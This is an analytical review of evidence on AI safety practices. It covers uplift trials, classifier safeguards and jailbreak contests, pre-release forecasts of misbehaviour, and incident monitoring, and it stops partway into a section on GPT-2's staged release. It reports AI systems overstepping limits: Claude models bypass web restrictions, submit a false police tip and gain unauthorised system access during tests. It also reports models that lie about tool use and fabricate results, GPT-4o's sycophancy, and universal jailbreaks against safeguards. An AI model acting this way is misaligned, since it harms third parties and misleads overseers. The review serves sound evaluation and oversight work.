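METR notes that four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and the reanalysis appeared about nine months after that. By then the models in the trial were more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

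The internet group's results should stay useful for longer, because they don't depend on any model. Experts had disagreed about how much novices could do without AI. The trial provided a baseline of 6.6% for the core tasks and 55.3% for cell culture, at least for Boston-area volunteers in a well-stocked laboratory. Later trials using the same tasks could be compared with this baseline, although they would still need their own internet groups.

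No trial seems to have repeated the laboratory work with 2026 models. Later trials have returned to testing how well people plan attacks. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon or the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran one in which 527 red teams planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The participants had some relevant education but weren't experts. One group planned with a model from the start, another planned without one, and a third planned without a model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

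The model's instructions sometimes earned ratings equal to an expert's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement in people's plans only for radiological attacks. A company that had looked only at the quality of the instructions could have concluded that the model was more dangerous than the comparison between groups suggested. However, people who revised their plans with AI also had a second day to work on them, and no group had a second day without AI, so the extra time could explain some of any improvement on that day.

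The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) includes a smaller trial in which 20 novices tried to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Most scored zero, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The report describes the trial as one piece of evidence among several.

Comparing Beam with another model is a reasonable way to estimate the extra risk of releasing Beam, since a malicious user could already turn to Kimi K3. But the comparison can't show how much either model helps users beyond what the internet provides. If every developer compared its model with the latest one available, each might report little uplift while the total uplift kept growing.

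Experts may gain more than novices from AI, or at least reach a dangerous level sooner. Anthropic reported in 2026 that biologists with doctorates wrote significantly better plans with its model Claude Mythos Preview than with the internet alone, though none of the plans was fully workable. No published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experts in a laboratory. METR expects such trials to be much harder, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

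### Whether to test or describe

Researchers disagree about what an uplift study should try to do. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends large, preregistered trials that can reliably detect a dangerous effect. It says they should have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, and gives a fivefold increase as an example. The reason is that missing a real danger could be far worse than a false alarm, which is the main worry in most behavioural research. The number of participants needed depends on how many succeed without AI.

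The paper also recommends that researchers who find no significant difference run an equivalence test, in which they state in advance the largest effect they could accept and then try to show that the true effect is smaller. If Active Site had set that limit at a fivefold increase, its main result would have passed, because the confidence interval ended at 2.62, but it would have failed with a limit of a twofold increase. The choice of limit matters because a fivefold increase in the internet group's success rate would have meant almost 33% of novices completing the core tasks.

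Even supporters of formal testing disagree about how strict to be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05, to avoid false findings. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* keeps 0.05 and warns that strict corrections for multiple comparisons can hide real risks. The cell culture result among regular attenders, with a p-value of 0.025, would be significant at 0.05 but not at 0.005. A strict threshold makes sense for a scientific claim that AI helps, but a company deciding whether to add safeguards may have good reason to act on weaker evidence.

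After their pilot at Los Alamos, Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies", because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail how people use AI, where they get stuck and what mistakes they make. In early sessions, for instance, a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. This led the researchers to suggest that refusing detailed help with laboratory equipment might limit misuse.

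However, differences between people are a good reason to recruit more participants, and random assignment is designed to handle those differences. The pilot had too few participants for its detailed observations to settle whether AI helped, yet Romero-Severson and colleagues still describe the results as consistent with uplift.

Their rule of thumb for sample size can also produce groups too small to detect rare successes reliably. For an attacker with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they suggest at least 100 people in the AI group, so that the study can detect successes that occur about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including at least one such success. A 95% chance would require 299 people, the same as the number of failure-free trials needed to rule out a 1% failure rate.

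The Active Site trial makes a good case for both registering outcomes in advance and describing what participants did. Registering the main outcome stopped anyone from presenting cell culture as the headline result. Other researchers then used the conversations and notebooks to find out why so many people had failed at cloning. Descriptions need checking too. The count of 56 people with the right materials was misleading until someone compared it with the notebooks.

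Money is less of an obstacle to these trials than time. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, which is between its estimates for creating two biology benchmarks, the VCT ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). But the trial occupied four people for more than a year, and companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore proposes running large trials about every six months, separately from any release, and using benchmarks in between.

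That schedule works only if a company can strengthen a model's safeguards after a later trial finds a problem. It would not work for a model whose weights are public, because people can keep copies and remove the safeguards.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also accept that nobody can run a laboratory study for every release. They suggest using a few large studies to identify where AI helps people, then turning those points into benchmarks that developers can run on each new model. The choice of DNA pieces in the Active Site trial is an obvious candidate for such a benchmark. Developers could test models' answers on a computer using the novices' own badly written prompts, and the trial's notebooks record how often novices using the 2025 models chose the wrong pieces.

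## Before-and-after measurements of safeguards

The AI group in the Active Site trial used models with their safety classifiers switched off, so the trial couldn't show how much protection the classifiers provide. That protection is easier to measure than uplift because a company can test the same model with and without a safeguard.

If researchers send the same prompts to a model with and without a safeguard and score the answers the same way, only the safeguard differs. A lower attack success rate with the safeguard is then good evidence that the safeguard caused the drop, apart from some chance variation in the model's answers. Researchers don't need random assignment because they test each prompt both ways. Few other studies of frontier AI safety support a causal claim so easily, though the claim applies only to test results.

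### Anthropic's classifiers

The best-documented case is a pair of classifiers that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how they work. Researchers write a list of rules, the "constitution", on what the model may discuss. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model turns these rules into a large set of harmless and harmful examples, which the researchers use to train the classifiers. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

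Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, reports that in the main comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet faced about 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safeguards. With refusal training alone, 86% succeeded. Adding the classifiers reduced this to 4.4%, which means they stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The classifiers raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

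The drop from 86% to 4.4% is too large to be chance, but the 10,000 prompts were all variations on ten questions about chemical weapons. The researchers also removed any prompts that failed against a model with no safety training, because an attack that fails anyway can't show what a safeguard does. The 86% is therefore not the success rate of jailbreaks in general. They also set the classifiers' thresholds partly by how many jailbreaks the classifiers caught in this dataset, which may have made the safeguard look more effective than it is.

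A second comparison separated the effects of refusal training and classifiers, using a sample of prompts from human red-teamers. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model with no safety training, 14% with refusal training, 2% with refusal training and a classifier on the prompts, and 0.5% with refusal training and both classifiers. Refusal training lowered the rate only slightly, but the red-teamers had written these prompts to get past a model that already had it. Many of the prompts also changed the meaning of the question, which is why even the model with no safety training rarely gave a harmful answer. Refusal training probably does much more against plain requests, since the small Llama model that Angell and colleagues tested rarely complied with them on a single try.

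The red-teamers were 183 active participants in a contest that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on nearly all the harmful questions in a field. They spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours trying, but none of them got the prototype to answer all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was hardly usable.

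In a public test of a newer system in February 2025, however, four people got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The company estimates that the 339 people who passed at least one question spent a total of about 3,700 hours on the test. Some conditions favoured the attackers, who got immediate feedback on their answers and faced classifiers that Anthropic left unchanged all week. In normal use, the company could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

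### Later versions

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned the system to use less compute. In the final version, a lightweight check of the model's internal activity screens every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more compute. Paid red-teamers attacked this version and three others. The researchers counted an attack as a serious flaw if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight harmful questions.

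| System | Serious flaws found | Real queries refused | Computing cost of safeguard, relative to previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final version | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* shows a clear saving, with the final version costing roughly 1% of the cost of running the model. The evidence that this version is harder to break is weaker. At the previous generation's rate, we would expect between three and four serious flaws in 198,000 attempts. If the two systems were equally robust and 14 flaws were spread at random over their attempts, the final version would have one or none about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different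 Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards partway through the series, so this isn't a clean before-and-after test.

Paid red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the final version. For the two-stage version, they had also found no universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, but outside experts found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort.

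Anthropic says the final version of its classifier refuses 87% fewer harmless queries than the original, 0.05% instead of 0.38%. But the previous generation in the table refused only 0.073%, and the final version's rate is about a third lower than that. Both intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the final one. Cunningham and colleagues also define the 0.05% as a share of all queries, so it may include some that the classifier was right to block.

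### The price of caution

Any filter can block more harmful requests by blocking more of everything. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's safeguards lowered its score in independent testing on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%.

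Anthropic retrained the biology classifier in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests. The company says it verified that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but it gives no figure, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifier became more accurate or only more permissive.

Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The US government responded by restricting exports of the model, which led Anthropic to suspend it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests, though it doesn't say how many more. This is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the reported problem, but a classifier trained on one attack may do much worse against a different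 one. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The announcement includes no results from those tests.

### How much effort an attack takes

When attackers adapt, the time or money they need is often more informative than the share of fixed prompts that succeed. The UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, but some took much longer to find than others. For two models released six months apart, the time AISI's experts needed to get help with biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. The institute links such progress to extra layers of protection, although comparing two different models can't isolate the effect of any one layer.

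The gains were also uneven. Models were often much easier to break on topics other than biology. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's red team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

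In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models and estimated the cost of an attack in dollars. For xAI's Grok 4.5, finding a universal jailbreak cost as little as $24 in cybersecurity, the model's weakest field, and $58 for one that worked in every field tested. Finding a jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

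These figures assume an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of Anthropic's contests. FAR.AI is less independent of Anthropic than of the other developers, since it had earlier helped red-team versions of Anthropic's classifiers.

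FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that their models would try to persuade people on topics such as radicalisation. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* says that newer models did this far less often, with drops of more than 50 percentage points in some cases. The companies may well have acted on the finding, but new models differ from old ones in many other ways that could also explain the drop.

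### Reporting both results

A low rate of harmful answers can mean that the safeguards work or that the model knows little. Suppose two models each give useful answers to 5% of dangerous requests, but without safeguards one would do so for 90% and the other for 6%. The 5% figure doesn't show that the first model is far more dangerous if someone steals it or gets past its safeguards.

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), four researchers at FAR.AI, argue that companies should report test results from before and after they add safeguards. They say the earlier results show how bad a failure could be, and so how tightly a company must guard the model, while the later results show whether the safeguards hold up. They would test refusals even in a model with no dangerous abilities, because its successor may need those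 refusals.

Their review of six companies found that only OpenAI had reported results both with and without safeguards, in its document on the o1 model. Anthropic reported tests of versions that seldom refused, but didn't say how often they did, and gave no results with safeguards. Google reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Meta published one sentence on its weapons-related tests of Llama 3.1 and didn't make clear whether the version tested had safeguards. Alibaba's tests were cursory, and DeepSeek's report on its V3 model included none. Outside evaluators mostly tested the versions available to the public, perhaps because they couldn't get the others. The review dates from March 2025, so it is weak evidence about current practice. By then, Anthropic had also published its before-and-after experiment on classifiers, but as a research paper on one safeguard.

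Bowen and colleagues also compared four models. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of 39 dangerous requests, while o1 complied with 10–15%. That gap is unlikely to be chance, even with so few requests, and a test of knowledge alone would have missed it. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the public models' multiple-choice scores as a stand-in. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter version of their argument, describes their cutoffs for dangerous knowledge and compliance as arbitrary.

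A separate test used versions of Meta's open Llama 3 models that had lost most of their tendency to refuse. These versions did about as well on the chemistry questions as the originals, which suggests that refusal training had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

One objection is that a company needs only one good argument that a model is safe, so if the model can't do anything dangerous, its refusals don't matter. That argument may be enough for a single release, but it doesn't measure the safeguards' effect. Another objection is that a version without safeguards is a security risk, since someone might steal it. Bowen and colleagues reply that companies can restrict access to it. Many companies already make such versions for their own tests, so reporting the results would often add little risk.

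### From blocked answers to less harm

All of these studies measure whether a model gives a harmful-looking answer, which is a surrogate for actual harm. UK AISI cautions that its measure of compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't capture whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. A successful attack can also make the model less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Someone who gets past the safeguards may therefore receive worse advice than the model would give without them.

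Sharma and colleagues tried to connect their results to harm with a simple model of a multi-step process. Their best red-teamer got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions, so they assumed an attacker had a 60% chance of getting such an answer at each step. An attacker who needed full details for all ten steps of a process would then have a 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, chance of getting them. They also allow for partial answers, and stress that the model is only an illustration. It assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, but one question had only four reported jailbreaks and another had more than 30. An attacker could also look up the missing steps elsewhere.

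A blocked answer prevents harm only if the person can't get equally good help elsewhere. Suppose a safeguard stops 95 of 100 people who would otherwise have got dangerous help, but 80% of those 95 get equally good help from another source. The safeguard then keeps the help from only 19 people. Nobody appears to have measured the real percentage, but alternatives are often easy to find. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, where participants could choose among several models, 89.6% reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the safeguards.

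Even so, safeguards on the most capable models can delay misuse. UK AISI cites estimates that open models, whose safeguards users can remove, trail the best closed models by four to eight months. Strong safeguards on the closed models could keep a new capability from most malicious users for roughly that long, giving defenders time to fix vulnerable software or prepare for an outbreak. The delay would be shorter if another company offered the same capability with weak safeguards.

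## Whether tests before release predicted behaviour after it

Safeguard tests use prompts that researchers chose, so they can't show how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. To find out whether a test predicts this rate, a company has to record a forecast before it releases the model, then compare it with the rate it observes afterwards. The forecast should also be more accurate than a simple guess, such as that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one.

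Few studies seem to have compared the results of tests before release with behaviour after it. The most detailed comparison comes from OpenAI, where Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 known kinds of misbehaviour. The same study also searched ChatGPT conversations for new kinds.

### Replaying old conversations

The researchers call their method deployment simulation. They take real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checks these replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model.

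Eleven of the 20 categories were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, more than half of them with GPT-5.4 and the rest with three earlier models. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective, but the researchers finalised those for GPT-5.4 before looking at how it had behaved. The table gives eight of the 20 results, as rates per 100,000 replies.

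| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

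The forecast for lying about tools was very good. The rate tripled, so assuming no change would have given a figure three times too low. The forecast for fabricated facts was less than half of GPT-5.2's rate, but the actual rate rose by a fifth. The worst forecast was 21 times too low, and it was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

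The forecasts did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. They were more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score depended heavily on a few common behaviours. A large gain on lying about tools and a large loss on fabricated facts almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining shortfall.

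Williams and colleagues point out that the method did better when behaviour changed. It beat the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. That is encouraging, but a company can't know before release which categories will change that much, and a no-change forecast is bound to do badly on those that do.

The timing of the forecasts also weakens the result a little. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, then improved the method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before they had seen the outcomes. The first set, the only one made entirely before the release, didn't significantly beat either the no-change assumption (p = 0.64) or forecasts from OpenAI's usual tests (p = 0.13). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers also corrected two errors in the figures for the rival forecasts,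 and both corrections made their own method look worse.

### How OpenAI's usual tests did

The study is also a rare check on the tests that companies already publish. OpenAI's system cards report how models respond to "challenging prompts", which are past prompts that drew bad answers from earlier models. Williams and colleagues checked whether these tests and their own method correctly predicted which kinds of disallowed content would become more common and which would become less common. With their own method, they made the prediction by comparing the simulated rates for the new and old models, which cancels out errors common to both.

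Over three releases, the simulations correctly predicted whether the real rate would rise or fall in 20 of 27 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 16. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulations were right in 12 of 13 cases and the challenging prompts in seven, which is close to chance.

Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concerned extremism. None of the four models gave an unsafe answer to those prompts, so the test couldn't detect any change, although the real rate rose, fell and rose again. Excluding extremism, the simulations predicted the direction of change correctly in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven. Ten cases are too few to show that one method is better, but the results suggest that the usual tests give some indication of whether a rate will rise or fall.

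Tests before release predicted the size of changes less accurately. On the challenging prompts about non-violent crime, the share of unsafe answers fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 to zero for GPT-5.4. In real conversations, the rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

A forecast of this kind can fail because users start asking for different things, or because the replay differs from the real product. To separate the two, the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo its own real conversations. The largest errors came mainly from the replay. Without the replay error, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. OpenAI suspects the main cause was a difference in how it generated the replies. It has since fixed that difference, but only another release can show whether the forecasts have improved.

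Twelve of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low, seven were too high and one was right to within rounding. Eight of the 11 forecasts for categories of disallowed content were too low. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, so a company deciding whether a rate is acceptable should allow for the true rate being higher than the forecast.

The study reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates, on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always a hundred times as common as others, and even a crude forecast would put them in roughly the right order.

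The same AI grader judged the simulated and the real replies, so if it consistently misses some kind of misbehaviour, the forecast and the observed rate can agree and both be wrong. For the typical category, the observed rate also varied more within a single release than it changed from one release to the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions after release.

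Outsiders can try the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time. OpenAI warns that people who volunteered their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects, and that people now use AI differently.

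Coding agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and networks that have since changed. OpenAI had another model imitate the responses of these files and networks for about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions. With the best set-up, an AI judge mistook the imitation for the real session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the simulations look realistic. To show that they predict behaviour, OpenAI would need to compare the study's forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what that model later did.

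This evidence does not validate tests for the most severe risks. OpenAI compared the two approaches and considers traditional evaluations better for rare but severe harms. If nobody has yet used a model to build a biological weapon, there is no observed rate to compare with a forecast.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's best-known failure to predict a model's behaviour came in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users excessively, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

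Before release, the update's results in OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, also seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. No pre-launch evaluation tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

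OpenAI's expert testers spend time talking to each new model before launch, and a few said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between good metrics and these vague concerns, and it launched the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

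The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test failed because it measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. Testing more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. Users' liking for flattery probably also helped cause the problem, because the update included a new training signal based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

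This case supports giving testers' instincts more weight, but it can't show how much, or whether companies should trust them over metrics. GPT-4o had received five major updates in about a year, and OpenAI doesn't say how often testers felt uneasy about the ones that turned out fine. If they felt uneasy about every update, their unease didn't help predict which ones would cause problems.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, let volunteers try some models early, and announce the known limitations of smaller updates.

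These promises are process evidence, and later results suggest that the underlying problem is still hard to forecast. Two categories in the 2026 study, encouraging emotional reliance on the model and reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, are close to what went wrong with GPT-4o. For both, the forecast rate for GPT-5.4 was slightly below GPT-5.2's, but the observed rate was higher. For emotional reliance, it was about two and a half times GPT-5.2's rate.

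### How closely companies watch their own tests

An observed rate includes only the incidents that monitoring detects. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam.

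Most of that delay seems to have been in noticing the tip rather than reporting it. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover what had happened.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups such cases into four kinds. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its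 internal evaluations.

Anthropic had already found gaps in its monitoring that summer. In July it disclosed three more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An evaluation partner had mistakenly connected the models to the internet, although the models had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The company's report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

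Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding them again is a useful check, similar to planting known flaws for a red team to find. But all four came from the same partner's tests and were much alike, so the check is little evidence of how well the search would find a different kind of incident. The cases Anthropic disclosed in October don't contradict the search's result, since the company considers them much less severe.

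In late August, Anthropic also introduced a classifier that monitors tests in real time. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks a model's attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. This should shorten delays, at least for the behaviour the classifier recognises.

These incidents can't be used to estimate a failure rate for Anthropic's public products, because they happened during tests and internal work, and in the cybersecurity cases the models ran without the safeguards that users get. They are better evidence of how long a problem can go undetected. Anthropic held all the transcripts and had every reason to check them, yet one incident went unnoticed for more than two months and another for about seven months. A few weeks without a known incident after a release are therefore weak evidence that nothing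 has gone wrong.

### Counting incidents

Public incident databases look like a more independent measure of outcomes. The AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*. The annual count was below 100 before 2022. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest monthly figure.

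The two counts differ because their compilers work differently. Human editors review each submission to the AI Incident Database. This makes the records more reliable but slower to appear, and skews them towards English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD's monitor automatically scans news in many languages. Both depend on somebody publishing a story. The totals also keep changing, even for past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

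The number of reports is roughly the number of uses multiplied by the chance that a use causes harm and the chance that someone reports the harm. Reports rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. If use doubled and the chance of a report stayed the same, harm per use fell by about 22%. If use and harm per use stayed the same but journalists became 55% more likely to cover AI failures, reports would also have risen by 55%. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* links the increase to wider use of AI, which is plausible, but the databases don't record use.

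Surveys that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey give a different picture. The share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, so the surveys don't show the problem spreading to many more organisations. Among those that reported an incident, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. These figures depend on what companies notice and are willing to admit, so they aren't obviously better than press reports.

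Disclosure can make a careful company look worse than one that never checks its transcripts and so adds no incidents to any database. Philadelphia police had filed the false tip as spam, and the public learned of it only because Anthropic found and disclosed it.

Many incidents also can't be traced to a model, let alone to a safety practice. Stanford HAI's examples from 2025 include fraudsters who used deepfake videos to pose as a Chinese actor, and others who used AI to copy the website of a bankrupt fabric shop. Readers can't tell from such reports whether the tools came from a company that red-teams its models. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler shortly after an update that relaxed its filters. This incident is more informative because the timing makes the update a likely cause, but it is one case, and databases rarely record when a company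 changed its safeguards.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes an effort to use language models to sort reports in the AI Incident Database, including a pilot study that compared eight models with expert reviewers. Better sorting would show which harms people report most, but it can't reveal harms that nobody reported.

### What companies would have to publish

To calculate a harm rate, outsiders need counts of harmful events and of uses for the same model and period. Incident databases record some of the harmful events but not the number of uses. The 2026 OpenAI study reports rates, such as 3.7 unsafe answers about self-harm per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but not the total number of replies. At that rate, a hundred million replies would include about 3,700 such answers, but readers can't tell whether the model wrote far fewer replies or far more.

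The rates also cover only part of the traffic, because the study left out business accounts, temporary chats, the coding tool Codex and everyone who doesn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A company could publish the number of conversations in each of these groups without revealing what anyone said. It could also publish rates for the groups it is allowed to check. It would also need to publish its definition of each harm and the grader's error rates.

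An unsafe answer is only a proxy for harm. To measure harm more directly, companies would have to report confirmed cases, such as injuries, frauds or break-ins that investigators had traced to a model, and explain how they found them. Companies would miss many cases, since users rarely tell them what they did after talking to a chatbot. But a consistent count of confirmed cases per use would at least show whether the rate was rising or falling.

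Stanford HAI reports that average scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades how much AI developers disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with large gaps in what they disclose about models' effects after release. A dated log of changes to each model's instructions and filters would take little work compared with most of the disclosures the index grades. Without one, outsiders who see a rate rise or fall partway through a release can't tell whether the safeguards or the users changed.

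## Staged release: what past releases can and cannot show

A staged release is supposed to limit the damage when tests before release miss a problem. Supporters claim that early users reveal problems while few people are exposed, and that defenders have time to prepare before attackers get equal access.

Early users provide a useful warning only if they run into a problem and the company hears about it and fixes it before the next stage. A dated record of reports and fixes would show whether that happened. Small stages will probably miss rare problems. If a problem occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a first stage of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of including at least one case. Users may also fail to report a problem, as in OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o, where people seemed to like the version that flattered them.

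A head start only helps if defenders fix something they wouldn't otherwise have fixed in time. Users must also install the fix before attackers get the same capability from a leak, a rival company or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. To see whether a head start helped, researchers would need dates for these events and some estimate of what attackers would have done with earlier access.

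### GPT-2

When OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, it feared malicious uses including fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the four stages of the release. In the table, parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and how many it has is a rough measure of its size. The credibility scores come from a Cornell University survey of people who read text from three of the versions.

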